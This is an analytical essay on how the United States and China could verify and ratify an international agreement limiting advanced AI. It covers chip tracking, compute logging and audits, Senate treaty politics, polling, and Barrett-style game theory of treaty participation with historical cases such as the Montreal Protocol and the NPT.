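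The IAEA learned in Iraq that checking declared sites was not enough. Before 1991, its inspectors mainly confirmed that nuclear material was where governments said it was. Iraq, which had promised not to build nuclear weapons in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology, passed these inspections while running a secret weapons programme, partly at a complex the inspectors regularly visited. They discovered the programme's scale only after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them far wider access. The IAEA responded with its 1997 protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places at short notice, test environmental samples for traces of undeclared work, and ask about activities that involve no nuclear material. Each government decides whether to accept the protocol.

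Inspectors had wider access after the 1991 Gulf War, but Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it did so because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured the world that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended, and this contributed to the 2003 war.

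### What inspectors could check for AI

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews verification methods on the assumption that well-resourced states will try to defeat them. Scher and Thiergart both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues drew up their proposal for a halt, so they have reason to hope that verification is possible. But they conclude that most of the methods need years of research, some of which is still missing two years later.

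**Chip production and sales.** Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so governments could count them at the factory and track them to their buyers to see how much computing power each buyer has. This is one of the less intrusive methods because it exposes purchases but not research. Scher and Thiergart think it is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Paper records and factory monitoring could start soon. A more advanced method would verify each chip's rough location from how quickly it responds to servers around the world, but that requires chips that can protect a secret digital key from their owners.

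Current controls suggest that chip tracking needs to improve. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped restricted chips reach China. Nobody has proved the allegations, but a rival government would want to be confident that such transfers could not happen unnoticed. A count of chips also tends to miss those sold before it began, and cannot show what any chip is being used for.

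Large data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide from satellites, much as capital ships were hard to hide from spies. Satellite monitoring needs no permission and exposes little. Site visits are more intrusive but just as feasible today. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could immediately begin counting chips and installing cameras to make sure the chips stay put. Neither method reveals what the chips are computing. Electricity readings might offer clues, but Scher and Thiergart doubt they would be reliable against a state that was trying to mislead. Small sites are also much easier to overlook.

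To find out what a data centre is doing with its declared chips, inspectors could have it log every job and then check that the log is accurate, for example by re-running a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. The data centre would also have to show that the logged jobs left too few chip-hours for a forbidden training run. This is the most informative check on development and also the most intrusive, because the jobs contain the developer's methods. *Verification for International AI Governance*, published by the AI policy think tank IAPS, outlines a way to protect those methods. Data centres would install special-purpose verification hardware, and both sides would verify a shared data centre that could check the jobs without revealing their contents. Nobody has built such a centre, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order".

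Companies could already use logging alone. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company record how many chip-hours it uses for each purpose and publish the percentages. In their example, research on new capabilities falls from 66% of compute to 20% when a company slows down. They acknowledge that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to deceive.

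An error of that size would hardly affect a check for a fall from 66% to 20%, but it could hide a single forbidden run. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the log could be wrong by 6%, about 430,000 chip-hours would be in doubt each month and roughly 1.3 million after three months, so the log could no longer be used to verify a ban on runs of a million chip-hours.

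Other designs would prevent forbidden work instead of looking for it afterwards. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how much data can flow in and out of small groups of chips. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code, and the method would probably require only minor changes to existing technology. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed manufacturing chips that can run models but are of no practical use for training them. One of them, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, said in an interview for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that such chips could also be made to run only approved models. The proposal relies on the small number of firms in the supply chain, and does not by itself address chips already in use that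 can train models.

Scher and Thiergart also thought that engineers would need less than two years to design and test one kind of secure processor, which would sit beside existing chips and report on their use. Those two years have passed, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that such tools are still not ready.

Testing a model shows what it can do, which indicates its danger more directly than a count of chips does. Foreign testers would not have to see the model's weights. A protected area of a chip can be set to run only code that both sides have approved, and to confirm that the model being tested is the one the developer uses. Early versions of this exist, but Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may not withstand an attack by a state. The tests themselves are a bigger weakness. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*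 that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A test can also miss abilities it was not designed to find, and it cannot assess a model that nobody submits.

Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal things that no sensor would, such as a project's purpose or the existence of a secret project. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking a wide range of claims, and arms inspectors have long relied on them. Interviews could begin as soon as governments allowed them. They are quite intrusive, because an engineer who can describe a violation can also reveal other secrets. The halt proposed by Scher and colleagues depends on them to enforce its limits on research, because a new algorithm leaves much less physical evidence than a data centre.

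The main gap is protection for whistleblowers. Tam, in *United States*, lists whistleblower protections in Connecticut's new AI law, and Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in Congress might support protections for AI staff. Both would help people who report dangers to American authorities. Someone who told a Chinese inspector about a secret American project would be in a very different position, and an engineer in China would take at least as great a risk by talking to an American inspector. An international agreement would need its own guarantees for whistleblowers, which neither government would find easy to give.

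### Why checks on computing power weaken over time

Most of these methods rely on the fact that training the best models takes enormous amounts of compute. But better algorithms reduce the amount needed for any given ability. If they halved it every year, a training run that needs 16,000 chips today would need 2,000 in three years. An agreement that monitored only sites with more than 10,000 chips would cover that run today but could miss it by then. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with a fixed limit on compute, which is that models trained just below it would be more capable each year, perhaps much more.

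Developers are also learning to spread one training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres. Scher and colleagues propose a much lower threshold, banning groups of more than 16 advanced chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Under that rule, inspectors would have to deal with universities and ordinary businesses as well as a few giant companies.

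Governments can respond by lowering the threshold, which brings in more sites, or by restricting research on algorithms, which means asking scientists what they are working on. Both make inspection more intrusive, so the trade-off gets worse over time unless verification technology improves faster than training does. Scher and Thiergart also note that an agreement may eventually have to cover further training after the first large run, and the everyday use of finished models, because limits on the size of that run do little to restrict either.

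### Checks that a rival would believe

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in the online journal Just Security, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, adds a verification model. It mainly argues that governments can constrain how advanced AI is developed and deployed in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. Unlike testing alone, monitoring this process could alert a government to a dangerous project before the model is finished, but it also brings auditors closer to the methods that companies and states most want to protect. How well this approach works between rivals will depend on who the auditors are.

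Independent auditing is becoming more common inside the United States. Tam reports that Illinois will require annual audits of developers from 2028, while federal bills with similar requirements have yet to pass. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI now allows some form of embedded evaluators. These audits and evaluations will produce records and experienced auditors that an international agreement could use. But Beijing would have little reason to trust an auditor chosen by Washington or an American company, and vice versa. Each side would want its own people present, or equipment it had helped build.

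The two governments have not begun to arrange either. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* notes that their new AI dialogue and incident channel have no verification mechanisms. Since neither limits what the two countries may develop, there is not yet much to verify. A crisis could change that quickly. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, expects a disaster to push the two presidents towards an emergency halt. He told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to confidently confirm that China had stopped does not exist today.

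Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful. They think governments could verify many agreements very soon if they had to, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. This is compatible with Harris's warning, since he was talking about technology, and they assume strong political will and cooperation from the monitored country. With today's tools, though, China and the United States would both have to let foreign inspectors stay in their most important data centres. Better hardware would let both sides ask for less access, but some of it has to go into chips and buildings years before anyone relies on it.

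## Approval at home and the time it takes

Even if two governments agreed on limits and inspections, each would still need its own country to accept the deal. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes this as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign governments while also needing support at home from legislators, ministries, companies and voters. Putnam calls approval at the domestic level ratification, whether or not it involves a formal vote. A country's "win-set" is all the agreements that would be ratified there, so a deal can succeed only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

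Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many times a year foreign inspectors may visit each large data centre. Suppose also that ten US senators insist on at least one visit, another ten on at least two, and so on up to ten, while China's leaders will accept at most eight. A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators are present, so it must provide for at least seven visits. An ordinary law usually needs 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so an agreement passed that way could provide for only six. The treaty rule helps American negotiators, who can truthfully tell the Chinese that the Senate would reject six. But if China's leaders would accept no more than six, the same rule would make a treaty impossible.

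American negotiators have used this advantage. During the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, the Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

A leader may also sign an agreement in good faith and then fail to win approval at home. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, as opposed to deliberate cheating. Inspections cannot prevent it, and a government that expects it has less reason to make concessions. Outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart, because a leader who has changed their mind can blame the legislature.

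Legislators compare an agreement with having no agreement, not with a better one. The less they think they would lose without an agreement, the smaller the win-set, which is the range of agreements they would approve. Putnam therefore expects self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains. A senator who thinks that AI poses little danger and that the American lead is safe would see little to lose by voting no on an AI agreement.

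Disagreement at home sometimes helps governments reach an international agreement. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and the United States agreed to stop controlling domestic oil prices. Putnam argues that a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and used that foreign pressure to win the argument at home. American officials invited other governments to press them harder on oil imports. Members of Congress who want to restrain AI companies could use a Chinese promise of restraint in the same way, because it would weaken the objection that American rules only help China.

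Putnam's basic model assumes that negotiators have no policy preferences of their own and only want a deal their country will accept. This assumption, which he drops later in the article, fits the United States in 2026 badly because Trump himself opposes international regulation of AI. The Senate may therefore never have anything to vote on. Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, also challenges the two-level theory, using archival research on those talks.

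### Legal routes in the United States

A president can make an international commitment in several ways, which differ in speed and in how long the commitment lasts. The table draws mainly on *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide for Congress.

| Route | Who must approve | Speed | Legal force between states | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
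| Treaty | President and two-thirds of senators present | Usually months or years | Binding | Presidents have withdrawn alone, though the Supreme Court has not settled whether they may |
| Congressional-executive agreement | President and both houses of Congress, by ordinary legislation | Usually months, less if Congress has authorised it in advance | Binding | A president may try to withdraw alone, but only Congress can repeal the law behind it |
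| Sole executive agreement | President | Days or weeks | Binding | A later president can usually end it |
| Political commitment | President | Immediate | None | Any president can drop it |

Scholars whom Mulligan cites estimate that more than 90% of US international agreements have been executive agreements of some kind. Both houses of Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement and the 1972 interim agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. An arms control agreement therefore doesn't always need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. But no court has ruled on which agreements a president must submit as treaties, and opponents of a major AI agreement would probably argue that it had to be submitted as one.

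Presidents acting alone can generally promise only what they already have the power to do. That would probably include setting up an incident channel or exchanging test results, but ordering a company to stop training a model would probably need a new law.

Domestic AI laws could make international agreements easier. Some lawyers argue that a president who already has the authority to carry out an agreement may conclude it without specific approval from Congress, provided Congress has not objected. The Obama administration used similar reasoning when it joined the Paris climate agreement. Critics consider this unconstitutional, and the Paris commitment was easy to reverse. Trump took the United States out in 2020, Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again in 2026. The Chinese government would have good reason to doubt that an AI agreement made this way would outlast the president who signed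 it.

Congress can also pass a law that overrides a treaty at home. According to the American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, the United States would then breach its obligation to the other parties.

The understanding between Trump and Xi on keeping humans involved in military decisions needed no approval from Congress. VOA reports that it did not appear in any written statement after their talks, so a later president would have no text to follow.

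### China and the European Union

In China, the State Council (the central government) negotiates treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies the important ones. In practice the Communist Party's leaders decide, so approval can be quick once they agree. China ratified the Paris Agreement less than nine months after its adoption.

However, ratification in Putnam's sense does not require democracy. In 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty, and China's armed forces, ministries and AI companies could likewise resist a deal that hurt their interests. Beijing can also delay. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and has not ratified it, although no opposition party could block ratification.

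The European Commission usually negotiates for the EU with authority from the member governments, which conclude most major agreements after the European Parliament consents. If an agreement also touches powers that members have kept for themselves, all 27 countries normally have to ratify it too. A broad AI agreement might well touch those powers, because national security remains a national responsibility. The EU can shorten the wait by applying parts of an agreement provisionally. It has applied parts of its trade agreement with Canada since 2017, though some national parliaments took years to vote.

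### Three votes in the US Senate

On 25 July 1997, before the Kyoto climate negotiations, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It opposed any agreement that set new emission limits for developed countries without also setting limits for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the US economy. The resolution was not legally binding, but negotiators could tell from it roughly which agreements the Senate would approve. The Kyoto Protocol set no such limits for developing countries. The Clinton administration signed it anyway in 1998, but never submitted it to the Senate.

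The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, did reach a vote. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for it, 19 fewer than the 67 it needed, and 51 voted against. Opponents argued that small tests could go undetected and that the United States might need to test its weapons to keep them reliable. The treaty had spent two years in a committee whose chairman opposed it. Senate leaders then scheduled the vote with less than two weeks' notice, which left supporters little time to answer these objections. President Clinton and 62 senators asked for a postponement, but the vote went ahead.

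The US Senate approved New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December 2010, a little over eight months after its signature. Thirteen Republicans voted for it. The previous treaty had expired a year earlier, ending American inspections in Russia, so rejecting the new one would have left the United States without them. Military leaders supported the treaty, and the Senate held many hearings. The Obama administration also promised to spend more than $85 billion over ten years on the country's nuclear weapons complex, spending that several Republicans wanted.

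*The Ratification Premium* (2018) examines whether hawkish presidents find it easier than doves to win approval for arms control. It finds that hawks have some advantage, but argues that dovish presidents can overcome it by making deals with other political leaders. Obama's nuclear spending looks like such a deal. By the same reasoning, if Trump ever wanted an agreement with China, he might win votes from Republican senators who would reject the same agreement from a Democrat.

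The differences between the three votes are informative, though three cases are too few to establish a general rule. New START required modest changes, restored inspections that senators valued, and gave sceptics something in return. Supporters of the test ban failed to settle doubts about inspections before the vote, and the Kyoto negotiators accepted terms the Senate had already rejected. An AI agreement that placed equally strict limits on China and the United States would meet the first demand in the Byrd–Hagel resolution. It could still fail the second, because a halt would impose heavy costs on the American economy.

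### How long entry into force takes

Most treaties also need ratification by enough other countries before they take effect. The table gives the time from signature to entry into force for five agreements, except that the Paris Agreement is counted from adoption. The last column shows how much the length of tasks AI can complete would grow over the same period if it doubled every four months.

| Agreement | Start | Entry into force | Months | Growth in task length |
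|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | 2.2 | 1.5 times |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 20 | 33 times |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | 15.5 | 15 times |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 51.5 | 7,500 times |
| Paris Agreement | 12 December 2015 | 4 November 2016 | 10.8 | 6.5 times |

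The four-month figure comes from 2026 estimates by Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, and the UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Both build on a measure developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The measure is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes at a set success rate.

The comparison suggests that an agreement's terms could be out of date before they take effect. If negotiators fix a list of banned capabilities or a compute threshold at signature, AI systems might be very different by the time enough countries have ratified the agreement. Negotiators could reduce this problem by letting a technical body update the details without a new treaty.

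But the growth figures do not measure danger, and the largest, 7,500 times, is not a forecast. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and 7,500 times 16 hours is about 60 years of full-time work, far beyond anything it has tested. The figure also depends heavily on the doubling time. At the seven-month doubling time METR found for 2019 to 2025, growth over the Chemical Weapons Convention's wait would be about 160 times.

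The treaty dates are an imperfect guide too. They leave out the negotiations, which began in 1958 for the partial test ban. They also include only treaties that entered into force, and the comprehensive test ban has still not done so after 30 years. On the other hand, governments can start complying before a treaty takes effect.

Even political declarations, which need no ratification, take time to negotiate. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press (2026). The summit is about a year away, which is enough time for three doublings at the four-month rate.

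### What Americans tell pollsters

Large majorities of Americans want stricter AI rules. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Given four options for what US companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Another 14% wanted them to keep the current pace and 5% wanted them to speed up, as El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

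Poll answers change when a question mentions losing the AI race. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety ahead of staying in the lead, although 69% said competing with China was important. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents to a Politico poll were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind other countries. In that poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The Politico result doesn't settle the question, because Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April survey in which most voters chose stricter rules even at the risk of losing the American lead.

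The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, tested how wording affects support for federal oversight of advanced AI. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) covers a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Support ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question. Most respondents preferred measures for safe deployment to either a ban or no rules.

These results are about American rules for American companies, so they do not show whether the public would accept a treaty with China, or Chinese inspectors in American data centres. Someone who supports independent safety standards might well oppose both.

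Party differences matter because neither party has held two-thirds of the Senate since the 1960s, so a treaty needs votes from both. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% of US adults in an October AP-NORC survey thought AI was developing "too fast", including about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans. Republicans were also more likely to call competition with countries such as China highly important.

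### What Congress is considering

The most demanding bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* adds that regulators would get full access to AI companies' systems, staff and facilities, which would also help with international inspections. Sanders wants Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty with the same aims, according to Hindustan Times' *'Hit brakes, ban superintelligence'*.

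The bill to ban artificial superintelligence, introduced in September, was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Its sponsors said it should be a top priority for Democrats if they won back both houses in November, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

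Bills with sponsors from both parties are more modest. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which would require audits of developers and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. The Frontier Act's suspension power might let a president carry out part of an international agreement without a new law. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

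### Whether public support moves governments

Research on American politics gives supporters of AI limits only modest encouragement. Jacobs and Page (2005), in *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?*, found that officials' positions followed those of business leaders most closely, then those of experts, and that the general public had little influence. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, studied nearly 1,800 proposed policy changes and similarly found that average citizens' views had almost no independent effect after accounting for wealthy people and organised interests. Critics reply that rich and average Americans usually want the same thing, which makes their influence hard to separate.

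The two test-ban treaties also suggest that public support is not enough to secure Senate approval. About four in five Americans supported the partial ban by September 1963, after President Kennedy had campaigned for it, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Support for the comprehensive ban was about as high in 1999, but the Senate rejected it.

Public opinion probably has more influence when politicians expect to lose votes over an issue. AI was prominent in some of the 2026 midterm races, mainly because of data centres, but the AP-NORC poll found that few Americans thought either party was better at handling it. A senator who votes against a popular AI agreement has little to fear from voters who support it but choose their candidate for other reasons.

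## How many states must join, and what brings in the rest

Even a government that could win approval at home may prefer to let other countries limit AI while it carries on. Economists call this free riding. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) models how free riding limits the size of treaties. Nobody can force a state to join a treaty or stay in one, so an agreement lasts only if its members prefer being in it to being outside it.

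### Why an agreement can stop at three members

In the simplest version of the model, each of N states can contribute to a shared goal, for instance by limiting its own AI development. A contribution lowers the contributor's payoff by c and raises every state's payoff, including the contributor's, by b. No state contributes alone, because b is smaller than c, but all would gain if all contributed, because N × b is larger than c.

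Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) describe the game in three stages. Each state decides whether to join, the members decide together whether to contribute, and then each outsider decides for itself. Outsiders never contribute. Members contribute only if there are enough of them for the combined benefit to cover each one's cost, c, which takes c/b members, rounded up. The agreement stops growing at that size, because another member would bear a cost of c and add only b to its own benefit.

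Suppose there are 20 states, b is 1 and c is 2.5. The stable agreement has three members, each gaining 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other two would lose by continuing and would stop, so the state that left would get nothing. A fourth state gets 3 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining. Full membership would give each of the 20 states 17.5, but no state outside the agreement has a reason to join.

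Larger agreements form in this model when there is less to gain. If b were only 0.2, 13 members would be needed to cover the cost, but each state would gain just 1.5 even if every state joined. Barrett (2000) concludes more generally in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that cooperation is often hardest where it would achieve the most.

Barrett argues that the threat of later punishment may not deter free riders, even though states deal with each other for decades. Punishment usually hurts the states that carry it out, so once a free rider has done its damage, they have good reason to renegotiate instead, and every state knows this in advance. He finds that full cooperation may therefore be impossible to sustain when three or more states are involved.

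### How benefits for members change the result

Suppose the agreement also provides a club good, meaning a benefit that only members receive. If it is worth 0.2 to each member for every state in the agreement, as access to a shared market might be, membership becomes more valuable as more states join.

| State deciding whether to join | Gain from joining without the club good | Gain from joining with it |
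|---|---|---|
| 4th | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| 7th | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| 8th | −1.5 | +0.1 |
| 20th | −1.5 | +2.5 |

From the eighth member on, states gain by joining. Each new member makes the club more attractive to the next, so all 20 join, and each ends up with 21.5. However, an agreement with three members is also stable, because the fourth to seventh states would lose by joining. Someone has to induce those four to join. Their losses total only 1.6, far less than what everyone gains afterwards, so the founders could compensate them.

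A minimum participation clause, under which an agreement takes effect only once a stated number of states have joined, can achieve the same result without payments. If the number is eight, a state can sign early without risk because it has no obligations until seven others have signed. If seven have already signed, the eighth gets 7.1 by joining. It would get 7 if it refused and the others went ahead anyway, so it joins even if it expects them to ignore the clause. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) describes such clauses as a response to uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate.

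Without a club good, a clause is much less reliable. A clause requiring all 20 states to join would in theory prevent free riding. But one state can stay out if the others sign, because it can foresee that the other 19 would still gain 16.5 each by dropping the clause and going ahead.

A ratification threshold can also give reluctant states bargaining power. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by developed countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States pulled out, the treaty could hardly reach that threshold without the remaining large emitters. Canada and Japan then insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests and land as a condition of ratifying, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008). The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is stricter.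 It requires ratification by 44 named states, so any one of them can keep it from taking effect.

### When two states matter more than the other eighteen

In Barrett's basic model, all states are alike, which is a poor description of advanced AI. Suppose instead that two of the 20 states build all the dangerous systems. When either one holds back, every state gains 10, but the state holding back also loses 15. Neither will hold back alone, but if both do, each has a net gain of 5 and the other 18 states gain 20 each. An agreement among only those 18 would include nine-tenths of the world's states but achieve nothing, because none of them builds the dangerous systems.

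Having only a few decisive states has some advantages. Barrett's pessimism about repeated dealings applies to three or more states, whereas two can threaten to retaliate directly if either cheats, provided they can detect it. The other 18 states can also compensate the two leaders. If each leader lost 22 points through restraint, each would be 2 points worse off overall by agreeing, and the others could cover both losses by giving up less than a quarter of a point each.

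The leading states probably want the rest to cooperate on chip supply rather than contribute money. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. A minimum participation clause for AI should therefore count computing power or name particular states, instead of counting how many states join. This would in effect give the United States and China a veto, but an agreement to limit advanced AI could not work without them anyway.

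Getting states to join is also harder for AI than in Barrett's model, where a free rider saves the same 1.5 however many others have joined. A state that keeps developing AI may gain more with each rival that stops, because it is more likely to finish first. If the gain from staying out grew by 0.2 with each new member, it would cancel the club good in the example, and membership would never reach a tipping point.

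Barrett (2022) contrasts cutting emissions with switching to a new technology, which countries may want to do once enough others have. Unlike a halt, shared AI testing standards could spread this way, because a developer would rather pass one widely accepted test than 20 different ones.

The number of states that must join will probably also grow as better algorithms and chips make training cheaper. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite estimates that the cost falls tenfold every two years. An agreement between the leading states would have to bring in other countries before those countries could afford to build dangerous systems.

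### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best-known example of a treaty that drew in the remaining states once enough had joined. It began with about two dozen signatories and now includes every member of the United Nations. Its negotiators included both a penalty for countries that stayed out and help for those that joined.

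The penalty was a ban on trade with non-members in the chemicals and in products containing them. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that each new member shrank the market left to outsiders, until they had little choice but to join. The threat was believable because members had their own reason to want the ban. If they had closed their factories but kept importing, production would have moved abroad.

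The same threat helped to keep members compliant. When Russia signalled that it would not comply, the other parties threatened, more or less implicitly, to restrict its trade, and Barrett judges that this worked. He argues that the worst a member can credibly do is behave like a non-member. A penalty strong enough to stop states from leaving should therefore also stop them from cheating, at least when others can see it.

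Developing countries had done little of the damage and feared the cost of new equipment. The protocol gave them ten extra years, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to pay for the change. It started with $160 million for three years, with $80 million more promised if China and India joined, which both did. Barrett thinks the payments also made the trade threat fair, since it would otherwise have forced poor countries to pay for a problem that others had caused. But he warns that payments alone rarely solve free riding, because something then has to make the rich countries keep paying.

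Substitutes for the chemicals were available or nearly so, and the companies that made the old chemicals could sell the new ones. Barrett's modelling in *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies* suggests that a fallback technology can increase cooperation considerably under some conditions. Having substitutes also makes Montreal an easier case than AI. American officials estimated that cutting the chemicals would benefit the United States even if no other country cut them, so in the model's terms its b was larger than its c. The treaty shows that trade restrictions can bring in hesitant countries when those countries have little to give up. It is much weaker evidence that trade restrictions could make a great power give up something it considers vital.

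Advanced AI has substitutes for some purposes. A hospital or a bank may manage well with today's models, or with narrower systems built for one task. But a military or economic lead over a rival has no obvious substitute.

### The non-proliferation bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 to keep them. All other members promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections by the IAEA. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament.

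Nearly every state joined, and far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many officials feared in the 1960s. It is hard to say how much of that is due to the offer of technology. West Germany and Japan, for example, also had American military protection, and many members had no realistic prospect of building a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

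The bargain has stayed unequal. The five still have their nuclear weapons, which many other members regard as a broken promise. Access to civilian nuclear technology is also no longer reserved for members. In 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports agreed to let India buy it without joining the treaty. They had strategic and commercial reasons, but other governments could conclude that a large enough country may get the technology without accepting the treaty's limits.

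Under an equivalent deal for AI, a few countries would keep the most advanced systems, and the rest would give up building them in exchange for access. This might slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. But the countries that kept these systems would also be the ones most likely to build dangerous AI first, so the deal would not reduce the main risk unless they accepted limits too.

### Access to markets

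Countries enforce international aviation safety rules by restricting access to their markets. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards and audits how well each country oversees its airlines, but has little power to punish anyone. The United States, however, can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, and China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet those standards.

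Finance works in a similar way without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards against money laundering. The FATF publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks then become warier of doing business there. Pakistan spent four years on one of these lists and passed a series of new laws to get off it.

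Threats to impose these penalties are credible because the penalties do little harm to the governments that impose them. A government that turns away an unsafe airline protects its own citizens. Cutting off trade in general would hurt it much more, so the target may dismiss that threat as a bluff.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015 to apply a general penalty anyway. Members of his "climate club" would adopt a common minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on everything they imported from non-members. *Earth stewardship* groups the idea with Montreal as a way to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a situation where states want to join if enough others do. A uniform tariff is less precise than one based on carbon content, but Barrett considers it practically impossible for officials to work out how much carbon went into every imported product. No government has yet founded such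 a club. The EU's carbon charge on imports, in full operation since January 2026, covers only a few products, such as steel and cement. It matches the price that European producers pay, so it removes an advantage that outsiders would otherwise have but doesn't punish them for staying out.

### Treaties without the major powers

Some governments have negotiated treaties without the countries that mattered most. In 1997, Canada and a group of mostly smaller states worked with campaigners to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel landmines, which the United States, Russia and China did not join. Even so, members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, legal trade in them has almost stopped, and the United States largely gave up using them for many years.

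The landmine ban has held up less well where the threat is greatest. Russia has used mines widely in Ukraine, the United States agreed in 2024 to supply some to Ukraine, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty. Their departure suggests the norm was strongest among countries that did not expect to need mines.

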